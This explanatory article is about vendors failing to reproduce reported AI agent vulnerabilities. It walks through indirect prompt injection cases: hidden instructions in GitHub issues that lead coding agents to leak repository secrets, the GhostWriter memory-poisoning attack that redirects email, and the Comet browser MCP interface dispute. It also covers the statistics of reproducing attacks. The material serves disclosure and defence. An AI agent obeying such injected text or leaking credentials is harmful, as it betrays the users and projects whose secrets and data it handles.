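# When a vendor cannot reproduce a reported AI agent vulnerability: evidence, test networks and disclosure rules

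## What does it mean when a vendor cannot reproduce a reported flaw?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions such as running commands, reading files or moving money. The best-known weakness of agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the agent treats as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The injection is indirect when the attacker's text is in something the agent reads for its work, such as a web page or a bug report.

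A researcher who finds such a flaw usually reports it to the vendor, the company or project that makes and maintains the agent. The report should include a proof of concept, which is the material someone else needs to carry out the attack and see its effect. The vendor's staff then use that material to try to reproduce the attack. Sometimes they fail and close the report, but the researcher has seen the attack work and insists that the flaw is real.

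### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects in repositories. In a public repository, outsiders can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs in response, and some of those jobs are now AI agents.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. He worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In the attack, an outsider writes instructions into an issue or a pull request. The agent reads them, runs commands and posts the repository's secret keys where the outsider can collect them. Guan's write-up, which survives as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*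 (2026), also records how each vendor replied.

Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid $100 that November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. It rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale, but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked one command and expanded the warnings in its documentation. Google paid $1,337. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google added more warnings to the agent's prompt without changing its tools. None of the three vendors published an advisory (a public warning to users) or a CVE record (a numbered public entry for a vulnerability), The Next Web reported, so people running older versions may never hear of the problem.

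GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the matter "a known issue" without significant risk and adding that its staff "were unable to reproduce" it. Guan says he responded with GitHub's own code, which he had found by taking apart the agent's program. It included a function that strips credentials from the environment of the agent's command shell and the list of names it filters. GitHub reopened the report and, in March 2026, paid $500. Its final message called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and a known consequence of the current design.

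The function was written to hide those credentials, which is good evidence that GitHub had not meant the agent to see them, but it did not make the attack easier to repeat. So Guan's argument probably weakened "known issue" more than "unable to reproduce". GitHub's first two answers also seem inconsistent, since a vendor that knows of an issue has presumably seen it happen. Perhaps GitHub knew of the general exposure but could not get this particular chain of steps to work. SecurityWeek reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings, but not whether anyone at GitHub ever repeated the whole attack.

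### From discovery to publication

Many vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers for valid reports under published rules, and many hire a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti to handle the reports. The researcher finds a flaw, works out what triggers it and writes it up. In *Raising the bar*, a post about its programme, GitHub asks researchers for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with supporting evidence, and what an attacker could achieve.

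The next step is triage, the first check of whether a report is valid and how serious it is. If the vendor pays for the service, the platform's analysts triage the reports. They remove duplicates and reports that need no action, as one of them explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, and pass on the valid ones.

The vendor then checks the report again. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page from another code-hosting company, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's result and to run their own reproduction tests in a dedicated space. They decide whether the report describes a feature, a duplicate, something outside the programme's rules or a real flaw. They give a real flaw a severity score and a due date. HackerOne calls a report at this stage Triaged, and its *Report States* tells users to treat the flaw as live and reproducible. A researcher's claim therefore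 has to be reproduced before it reaches the engineers who could fix the flaw.

After the fix, the researcher may retest, and if the attack no longer works, the vendor marks the report Resolved. Publication varies more than any other step. The vendor may issue an advisory and a CVE record, and the researcher may publish an account of the flaw, often after an agreed delay. In the GitHub Actions case, the public got only the researcher's account and the press coverage that followed.

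A report can also stall at an earlier stage. If the analysts cannot repeat the attack, they can ask for more information, and HackerOne automatically closes the report as Informative if it waits more than 30 days for that information. GitHub also labelled Guan's report Informative, but apparently for quite different reasons.

### Five answers that sound alike

A vendor that turns a report down may mean any of five things, and the researcher needs different evidence against each.

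When a vendor cannot reproduce a reported flaw, it means the vendor's attempt failed, not necessarily that the flaw is absent. The researcher can help by sending the version, the settings, the exact input, the date, and the number of tries it took, since the same text can work on one run of a model and fail on the next. The vendor should also tell the researcher what it ran and on which version, because otherwise neither side can find the difference between the two tests. A successful reproduction by a third party settles the question better than further argument.

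A vendor may also have been unable to read or understand the report. In that case nobody has tested the flaw, and the vendor's reply is not evidence for or against it. A shorter report with numbered steps fixes this. GitHub complains of multi-page theoretical narratives and AI-generated filler that bury the finding, and a triager with a long queue may well stop reading before reaching it.

The third answer a vendor can give is that the attack works but needs a setup nobody uses. Evidence against this includes the product's default settings, the vendor's own installation guide, and a count of public projects with the same configuration. Guan acknowledges that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from a copy of the repository. He adds that some repositories lift this protection, but he does not say how many, which leaves a gap in his case.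 Later research on similar agents addressed the question differently. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes how the security firm Novee found a separate set of flaws in coding agents running in the vendors' own repositories under default configurations, a setup those vendors can hardly call unrealistic. Anthropic assigned a CVE number to its flaw, Google rated its own at 10.0, the top of the scale, and OpenAI hardened its repository.

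A vendor may also reply that the attack works but the behavior is intended. More recordings of the attack won't help, since the vendor already agrees about what happens. The researcher has to show the agent crossing a boundary that the vendor itself set in its documentation, code or bounty rules. Guan's filter function was evidence of this sort. Under GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot, the feature is working as designed if text in an issue steers the agent within its own repository, but a report may earn money if the agent reaches secrets or code beyond that repository.

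The line is open to dispute. GitHub holds that users who feed untrusted content to an AI tool have chosen to trust that content and are responsible for what follows. That is reasonable when someone asks an agent to analyse a stranger's code, but less so for the Copilot attack, because the page the user saw before assigning the issue to the agent did not show the hidden instructions. In the other two attacks, the job started automatically when the outsider filed the text, so no user made a choice at that point. A vendor could still reply that the project's owner chose to install the agent and give it secrets.

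The last answer is that the flaw works but is minor. To challenge it, the researcher has to show what the stolen credential gives access to, who can start the attack, and what the victim must do first. The size of the bounty is a poor guide to severity. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated critical, and GitHub paid $500 for one it had called insignificant. GitHub's general list of findings that earn no bounty also does not always distinguish between the last two answers. It gives "working as intended" and accepted low risk as grounds, without always making clear which one applies.

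The platforms add to the confusion, because their closing labels do not match one another. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* has a label for reports that staff could not reproduce. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* puts those reports together with incorrect ones and with behaviour that is no vulnerability at all. The nearest matches, which are approximate, look like this:

| The vendor's answer | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Intigriti |
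|---|---|---|---|
| We could not repeat it | Not Applicable | Not Reproducible | Not Applicable |
| We could not understand the report | Needs More Info, then Informative after 30 days | Not Reproducible | Not Applicable, or Spam if nonsensical |
| It works only in a setup nobody uses | Informative, if the rules exclude that setup | Out of Scope, if the rules exclude it | Out of Scope, if the rules exclude it |
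| It works but we intended it | Informative or Not Applicable | Informational | Not Applicable |
| It works but is minor | Informative | Informational | Accepted risk |

An outsider can learn little from a report's status label until the vendor explains it. On HackerOne, "Informative" means that the report contains valid information but needs no action, which is hard to reconcile with a message that the attack did not work. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* distinguishes these cases and says a vendor should choose Informational for a reproducible issue that it will not fix.

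### How much a failed attempt proves, and how much a video proves

A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is evidence against it only to the extent that the attempt would have succeeded if the flaw were real. Often it would have failed anyway. The vendor's tester may have a different version, a stricter setting or far less time than the researcher had, and the researcher may have left out a step that seemed too obvious to write down. Bugcrowd is suitably cautious, describing such a flaw to researchers as one that staff cannot reproduce "based on the information given" and to vendors as "not reproducible at this time". Neither phrase means that the product is safe. GitHub first reported that it could not reproduce one exposure, but eventually accepted that the exposure was a consequence of its own design.

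A failure to reproduce a flaw seriously weakens the claim when the vendor has run the researcher's exact material on the stated version many times, with the researcher there to correct mistakes. Outsiders also should not assume that every closed report describes a real flaw. GitHub reports a sharp rise in submissions with no proof of concept, or with attack scenarios that fail when examined.

A researcher's video can appear to show a flaw that doesn't exist, and a report without a video can describe a real one. The security researcher Joshua Rogers says a Bugcrowd triager refused one of his reports because it had no video. Rogers objected that he could stage a convincing recording on his own machine without exploiting anything. He then contacted the software's developer directly, and the developer fixed the flaw.

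Even an honest video shows only one successful run on a machine the researcher set up. It doesn't show how many runs failed first, which protections were off, or whether an ordinary user would take the step that starts the attack. A video can still help a triager who is stuck on a written instruction. Salesforce's *Achieve success with your vulnerability report* reasonably lists screenshots and videos as backup documentation, alongside the steps to reproduce, the affected feature and the role of the person who can launch the attack.

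### What each side stands to gain

Researchers gain money and standing when people believe a flaw is real. The sums in the GitHub Actions case were small, and publicity was probably worth more. Guan presents the work as the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents, and he mentions in his author's note that more than thirty outlets covered his earlier research. On HackerOne, a researcher gains seven reputation points for a resolved report and loses five for one marked Not Applicable.

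Security firms also have products to sell, which tempts them to claim slightly more than their evidence supports. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* describes an announcement by the security firm Wiz that was only half true. Wiz correctly said that its autonomous agent had found and exploited a live flaw in code belonging to the data company Snowflake. It also said that GitHub's AI had written the flaw, but that claim rested on a line of metadata attached to a code change and was discredited within about eight hours.

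Vendors have reasons to overlook real flaws. A confirmed flaw takes up engineering time and does some harm to the vendor's reputation, and a prompt injection flaw may have no complete fix. Paying for one such report also encourages others like it. But a vendor that dismisses a real flaw risks worse publicity later. Weak reports are also a real burden, and GitHub says some bounty programmes have shut down entirely because of the volume. GitHub has responded by offering branded merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings that still lead to a fix.

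The labels used to close reports give both vendors and researchers a reason to accept an unclear answer. On HackerOne, a researcher loses no points when a report is closed as Informative, so a vendor can use that label to refuse the report gently, and the researcher has less reason to object. Intigriti calls this "kind rejection" and warns vendors against it. The same company can also both receive reports and make them. Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub at first rejected Guan's report, has itself reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose secrets when the agent processed untrusted content.

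## Why can an attack work for the researcher and fail for the vendor?

The same attack on an AI agent can work on one run and fail on the next. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Ordinary software is more consistent, so a crafted file that crashes a program on the researcher's machine will usually crash the same version on the vendor's.

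Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. When they reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, many did not work reliably even on the same model. At least half of the reruns succeeded in the Claude and GPT families, but a vendor that tries a real attack only once still has a fair chance of missing it.

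### How many tries are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works one time in ten, ten tries all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The vendor needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

| Success rate per try | Chance that ten tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
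|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A vendor whose attempts all fail can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the attack's success rate. The usual limit is the one-sided 95% upper bound, the success rate at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. After ten failures the bound is about 26%, so the vendor can say only that the attack probably works less than about a quarter of the time. The bound is 78% after two failures, which rules out very little, and 3% after a hundred.

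### Luck or a different setup?

Suppose the researcher sees 6 successes in 10 runs and the vendor sees none in 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would split the results at least this unevenly. If the two setups are equivalent, the six successes were equally likely to fall on any six of the twenty runs, and there are 38,760 ways to choose those six. In 210 of them, all six runs belong to the researcher, a probability of about 0.0054. Having all six on the vendor's side would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is double that, about 0.011, which suggests that the setups probably differ.

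If the researcher has 2 successes in 10 runs and the vendor has none in 10, there are 190 possible pairs of runs in which the two successes could fall, and 45 of them belong entirely to the researcher. Doubling that proportion gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.47. Luck easily explains such a difference, but twenty runs are too few to tell whether the setups are the same. If the proportions held up over 30 runs each (6 successes against none), the p-value would fall to about 0.024. With ten runs each and no successes for the vendor, the researcher needs at least five successes to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

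If a researcher tries fifty wordings and reports the one that worked, that wording probably succeeded partly by luck, and its success rate will tend to drop when anyone tries it again. The researcher should count only the runs made after the wording is final, and both sides should choose the number of runs beforehand.

### What changed after the report

If chance is an unlikely explanation, the researcher can repeat the attack on the day the vendor tests it. If the attack no longer works for the researcher, something has changed since the report. If it still works for the researcher but fails for the vendor, there is some other difference between their setups. This check takes little effort and rules out about half of the possible causes.

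The vendor may have fixed the flaw before testing the attack. Pistachio describes reporting a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and seeing the report's status change to "reproducing". Three days later, the researcher returned to add evidence and found that Copilot already behaved differently, although Microsoft's procedure places work on a fix at a later stage. A tester who started that day would have found nothing and could honestly have reported that. An unrelated update might have had the same effect. To check whether a change to the product explains the result, the vendor can compare the test date with its change records or run the attack on the earlier build.

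The vendor may also have replaced the model. Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of attacks against two generations of Google's Gemini, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may be because competitors had developed some of the attacks against the older model. Anthropic reports a proportionally larger drop in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing. An automated attacker working on coding tasks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Running the same text on the exact version the researcher used would test whether a model change explains the different results. The vendor can probably do this, but outsiders often can't once a hosted product has switched to a newer model.

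An attack that depends on a live web page can also fail for the vendor because the owner has edited the page or because the site sends different text to visitors in different countries. Both sides should test against a saved copy at a fixed address. If the attack works on the copy but not on the live page, the live page is the cause of the failure.

### What differs between the two setups

Along with the user's request, an agent's model receives a system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) and a list of the tools it may use. A researcher who calls the model directly may be testing it without the system prompt and tool list that customers get. The vendor's tester should first copy the researcher's prompt, tools and settings exactly, then replace them one at a time with the vendor's own until the attack stops working.

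Such differences can determine whether an attack succeeds. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, while in a system where the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Changing even one setting can raise or lower the success rate. The Opus 5 card gives results for Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. In the coding tests, thinking cut the attacker's success from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts. In the browser tests, the attacker had a higher success rate with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%).

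Many vendors also run filters on their own servers, where the researcher can't see them. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and some of its products have a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. With both running, the attacker's success rate in the browser tests fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic adds that the product, Claude Cowork, never runs without safeguards, so the higher rate applies to a setup that no customer has (whether such a result should count against the product is disputed). To find out whether a filter stopped the attack, the vendor can run the attack with the filter on and off and check the filter's log for a block.

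Wording can also determine whether a filter catches an attack. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote the same attacks in two styles, as orders and as polite statements of false facts. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. A triager who paraphrases a reported attack may trigger a filter that the original text gets past.

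Vendors often use staged rollouts, which release changes to some accounts before others. The researcher and the vendor's tester may therefore be using different software under the same name and version number. To check for this, the vendor can look up which features were active on the researcher's account, and both sides can run the attack at the same time from several accounts.

Sometimes an attack fails for the vendor because the written report did not convey a necessary step. In August 2025, Adam Logue reported an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and Microsoft at first had trouble reproducing it. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Microsoft confirmed the attack on 8 September, after several exchanges that included video proofs, and fixed it by 26 September. The attack needed the user to take some action, which may have been the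 missing step.

### Memory, and attacks that work in stages

Many agents keep notes about their user from one session to the next. A researcher's account may hold months of such notes, including traces of earlier attempts at the attack, while a vendor's test account is usually empty. One can check whether this matters by running the attack from a fresh account, then from an account loaded with a copy of the researcher's stored memory. If only the second attempt works, the attack depends on something in that memory.

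Memory also lets an attack unfold over days or weeks. Torres and colleagues built such an attack, called GhostWriter, against office assistants. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false statement, for example that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the statement to its memory. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it uses the saved address and sends the message to the attacker. A vendor that sends the email and watches for immediate harm won't see any, however many times it repeats the test.

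The team tested GhostWriter on five memory systems, each with four language models, in 16 scenarios with five runs each. Before every scenario, they reset the agent's memory to the same snapshot of a simulated working week. The agents stored the false statement about 98% of the time, and the memory changed what they did about 60% of the time on average.

Multiplying the two figures gives 59%, but that may not be the success rate of the whole attack. The team describes activation as measured "after retrieval", which implies that the agent must first find the false memory among all the others. Retrieval succeeded about 94% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the rate was sometimes much lower with the other two models, falling to 57% in one case. If the 60% covers only cases in which the agent had retrieved the memory, the whole attack works about 55% of the time (0.98 ×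 0.94 × 0.60) on the first two models, and about a third of the time when retrieval is at 57%. If the 60% already covers every run, the whole attack works 60% of the time. The multiplied figures are rough in any case, because they combine averages taken over different sets of models. Torres and colleagues give a combined rate only with their own defence switched on. The strictest form of that defence cut the average rate to below 12% on three of the models and to about 20% on the fourth.

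A partial defence like this one makes a failed reproduction harder to interpret. If an attack succeeds on 12% of tries, ten tries will all fail about 28% of the time, so a vendor that had added such a defence could see every test fail and still have a vulnerable product.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar attack from start to finish, in which a document plants a false memory about the user. The agent must store the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. All three steps happened in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of the assistant's conversation and advice, depending on the setup, and in up to 66% of one group of tests in which it used tools. The paper also measured each step separately, because some models rarely got past the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in only 15 of 200 cases aimed at the agent's actions, while GPT-5.5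 stored it in up to 99.8% of cases.

Success rates for single stages of an attack are easy to misread. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the share of retrieved memories that led the agent to do what the attacker wanted, but its introduction gives the same range as the share of stored memories that the agent retrieved. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) criticises some earlier benchmarks for starting with a memory store that is already corrupted. Those benchmarks measure only the later stages, and the full attack can't succeed more often than those stages do and will usually succeed less often.

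When a staged attack fails, the vendor should find the stage that failed. It can read the memory store after the email arrives, list what the agent retrieves when the user makes the later request, and check what the agent does. It should also confirm that the agent can do the ordinary task without an attack. In the GhostWriter tests, one pairing of a memory system with a small model had a low activation rate partly because the agent asked needless questions and called the wrong tools, which did not make it safer in any useful sense.

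The choice of memory system can even reverse the result. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks while the other systems store mainly facts, was the least vulnerable to GhostWriter. But an ordinary prompt injection succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never worked on most of the others.

### When repeated tries are not independent

All the calculations above assume that each try has the same chance of success and that one try doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable when a tester sends the same text to the same version and starts each run from a clean state. They fail if the agent remembers the previous attempt, or if the vendor's abuse monitoring restricts the account after the first one. They also fail if the tester sets the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, so ten runs may provide no more evidence than one.

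An average success rate over many scenarios can hide the one where an attack works. Anthropic's card reports 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 across 14 screen-operating scenarios, with thinking on and no added safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times, all in a single scenario where the success rate was about 7.5%. A researcher working on that scenario would probably succeed within a few dozen tries, while a vendor that tested one of the others would find nothing in 200.

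Published figures for one attempt and for many show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older model tested by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives a later result for Opus 4.6. The figures for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from the July 2026 card, whose test used 1,130 attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. The table's last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

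| Model | Reported by | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

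In every row, repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. A vendor therefore can't make up for testing the wrong scenario by running it more times, and should use the researcher's own scenario.

These rates also depend heavily on who chose the attacks. In Anthropic's comparison, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. Attackers got through within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol did worse than Luna in OpenAI's own August 2026 tests of indirect attacks, at 3.77% against 2.94%. TechRepublic rightly adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. A vendor can't reject a report by pointing to a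 low average, because the researcher's claim is about a particular text in a particular setting.

### Minimum reproduction rates in bounty rules

A bounty programme can deal with randomness by setting a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) did this in March, when it opened a bounty for safety problems in its products. If a report concerns third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims. This protects real users, but the researcher's success rate then comes from accounts with less history than most customers have.

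The rule makes some sense. Triage staff can quickly check an attack that works 50% of the time, since five tries give a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. Attacks can also meet that threshold, since the successful ones that Dziemian and colleagues reran on Claude and GPT models worked again about half the time or more.

But the success rate is a poor measure of harm. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time and 1,000 users each open the poisoned page once. About 200 of them lose data, yet the attack falls far short of OpenAI's minimum. An attack that works 60% of the time, but only on the 1% of users with an unusual setting, would meet the minimum and harm about six people. A lower minimum would also add little work to testing. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a vendor needs 14 tries if the attack works 20% of the time and five if it works 50% of the time, and it can automate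 the extra tries.

OpenAI's announcement does not set a number of runs, and with few runs, luck decides many borderline cases. If a tester runs an attack ten times and accepts it if at least five runs succeed, an attack that works half the time has a 38% chance of being rejected, and one that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of being accepted.

The announcement also doesn't define what counts as one try. An attacker who can email a user once can usually do so four times. If the tries are independent, an attack that works on 20% of emails has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4) of succeeding at least once in four emails. The attack therefore meets OpenAI's minimum if success is counted per targeted user, but not if it is counted per email. A researcher with such an attack should report both rates and the number of emails used to calculate each.

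## When does a demonstration count against the product people use?

A vendor may see an attack work and still reject the report because the researcher first set up something an ordinary customer never would. The security firm SquareX and Perplexity had such a dispute in November 2025 over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. They agreed on most of what SquareX had done, but not on whether it exposed a flaw.

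### The dispute over Comet

Browsers normally isolate web pages and extensions (small add-on programs) from the rest of the computer, so a malicious page can't start programs or read files. The Comet browser had an interface, the MCP API, that bypassed this barrier by allowing commands to run on the user's machine. It was named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. On 19 November, SquareX warned in a press release, *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025), that Comet's built-in extensions could use the interface to take full control of a device.

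Comet installs two such extensions by default. Comet Agentic carries out the agent's tasks, and Comet Analytics processes browser data and monitors what Comet Agentic does. Neither appears in the browser's extensions panel, so users can't switch them off. Both communicate only with perplexity.ai and its subdomains.

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes how researchers made a malicious extension with the same identity as Comet Analytics and sideloaded it, meaning they installed it by hand from their own computer. To do this they turned on developer mode, a browser setting for people who write extensions. The fake extension put a script into a perplexity.ai page, and the script passed a command to Comet Agentic, which used the MCP API to start ransomware. The page where SquareX published this also advertises its own browser security product.

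Perplexity rejected the findings. In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, a spokesperson called them "fake security research" and the scenario "contrived". Perplexity pointed out that a person, not Comet's agent, had turned on developer mode and loaded the malware, and denied that Comet ran local commands without consent. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, the company said that users set up local MCP tools themselves, specify the command to run and confirm any further command. It added that this was SquareX's second false report.

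SquareX accepted the point about developer mode. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, said in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that the company had never claimed Comet loaded the extension by itself. He said it chose this method because it could show the danger without breaking into Perplexity. According to Sharma, a real attacker would more likely exploit a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, which lets an outsider run a script inside someone else's web page, or intercept the user's network traffic, since either would require the user to do less.

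The two companies contradicted each other on consent. SquareX said its researchers had installed no local MCP tool and never saw a request for permission. It said the ransomware ran as soon as they reopened Comet, and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. Sharma went further and said the attack worked on every Mac and Windows installation "without any additional configuration", which is hard to reconcile with the need for developer mode. He may have meant only that nobody had to set up MCP first.

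The companies also disagreed about the original report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and had heard nothing when it published 15 days later. Perplexity says it received a link to a Google document that it couldn't open, asked for access and got no answer. Both could be telling the truth if Perplexity's request never reached SquareX. If Perplexity's account is right, its staff had no chance to test the attack before publication, so the silence SquareX reports is not evidence for or against the flaw.

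Soon after SquareX published, its demonstration stopped working and returned the message "Local MCP is not enabled". SquareX called this a silent update. Perplexity confirmed that it had disabled the interface out of an "abundance of caution" and said the publicity would lead others to try their own attacks. SquareX welcomed the change.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Comet had an interface for running local commands | Both companies |
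| The demonstration needed developer mode and a sideloaded extension | Both companies |
| Perplexity disabled the interface | Both companies |
| Commands ran without a request for permission | SquareX; Perplexity says Comet requires consent |
| Three outside researchers repeated the attack | SquareX only, with no names in the press coverage |
| SquareX tried to report the flaw on 4 November | SquareX; Perplexity confirms an approach but says it could not open the report |
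| SquareX had published false research before | Perplexity only |

Outsiders can mostly rely on the first three rows, because the two companies agreed on them despite having opposite interests. The outside replications would be the most valuable evidence in the table if the researchers had published their names, the Comet version and a recording of a clean installation. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their safety records, lists the MCP API among Comet's reported problems, but that entry only records the dispute and adds no new test.

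### A dangerous capability and a way to reach it

SquareX claimed that Comet contained an interface through which an extension could run programs on the computer without asking the user, and that an attacker could reach that interface on an ordinary user's machine. Perplexity's objection about developer mode applies only to the second claim. It explains how the fake extension got into the browser, but not why Comet then let it start a program.

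The evidence for the capability is strong. SquareX showed the interface at work, and Perplexity described it as the way Comet runs MCP tools locally. Perplexity can reasonably dispute the word "hidden", because Geekflare's *Local MCP Support Coming Soon to Perplexity’s Comet Browser* had already reported that local MCP was in Comet's test builds. But the article described the feature as not yet live, and an ordinary user could hardly have learned from it that the browser's own extensions would be able to run commands.

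The remaining dispute about the capability claim is whether Comet asked the user for permission. Both companies may have correctly described what they saw. Perplexity was describing a user who adds a local tool in the intended way, while SquareX's extension sent its command straight to the interface. If Comet asked for consent in its menus but the interface didn't check for it, a normal user would see a request and SquareX would not. Perplexity could test this by installing the earlier version on a clean computer, sending the same command and recording the screen. Outsiders may find the test harder if Perplexity can switch off the interface from its own servers.

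SquareX had much less evidence for reachability. It named several ways in, and warned in TechRadar's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser may have some concerning security flaws* that a single XSS flaw, phished employee or insider would be enough, but it demonstrated none of them. SquareX had a good reason not to break into Perplexity's systems, since doing so could have harmed real users and would probably have been illegal. But its warning describes what would follow from a break-in and doesn't show that an attacker could get in.

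The demonstration covered part of the XSS route. The fake extension placed a script in a perplexity.ai page, and an attacker exploiting an XSS flaw on that site would also have a script running there. From that point the two attacks probably proceed the same way, although browsers sometimes give an extension's scripts abilities that a page's own scripts lack. SquareX didn't show an XSS flaw through which the script could get in.

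Research by the security firm Hacktron makes that gap look a little smaller. Hacktron read the code of a Comet extension and found that it accepted messages from any subdomain of perplexity.ai, so an attacker would need a flaw on only one subdomain, not necessarily the main site. The finding concerns access to the extension, though, and does not by itself prove that such a message could start a program through the MCP API.

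Perplexity replied, correctly, that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards. This is a fair objection to any confident estimate of how likely a break-in was. It is a weaker defence of the design, because users couldn't inspect those safeguards either, and if they failed, the damage could spread from Perplexity's website to its customers' computers.

The later update is further evidence that the capability existed, since Perplexity had something to disable. It doesn't show that an attacker could reach the interface. A company can reasonably remove a dangerous feature even if it thinks an attack is very unlikely, particularly when the feature is little used and a press release has just drawn attention to it. Sharma said that agent tasks that did not use the interface would still work, so Perplexity probably lost little by disabling it. The change also blocked every possible route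 to the interface at once, so outsiders can't infer from it that any particular route was open.

Perplexity would have conceded that attackers could reach the flaw in its product if it had published an advisory describing who could carry out the attack and how. Critics who treat every precautionary update as an admission that the product was vulnerable give vendors a reason to delay the next update.

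### Listing the preconditions

A precondition is something that must already be true for an attack to work. To judge a demonstration, a reader can list all of its preconditions, including any preparation before the recording began, and put each into one of four groups. A default precondition is true when the customer installs the product and changes nothing. A recommended one is true for customers who follow the vendor's instructions. A common one results from a choice that many customers make. A contrived one is true only because the researcher arranged it, and nobody can explain how it would arise in real use.

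The reader should then ask who controls each precondition. An unusual setting offers little protection if the attacker can switch it on or easily persuade the user to. If 2% of users have developer mode on and an attacker can persuade 5% of those to install a bad extension, the attack reaches one user in a thousand. But if the attacker's instructions also explain how to turn on developer mode, the attack can reach users outside that 2%, and the number of victims depends on how many people will follow both steps.

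A third question is what the attacker already has before using the reported flaw. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software maintainer known as defnull complains about reports that assume an unrelated break-in and then present its consequences as a new flaw. In one such report, an attacker who has stolen a website's secret signing key can forge its cookies (small files that a site stores in the browser) and run code on the server, but the real problem is the theft of the key. Defnull advises readers to judge only the damage that the reported flaw adds to what the precondition would cause anyway.

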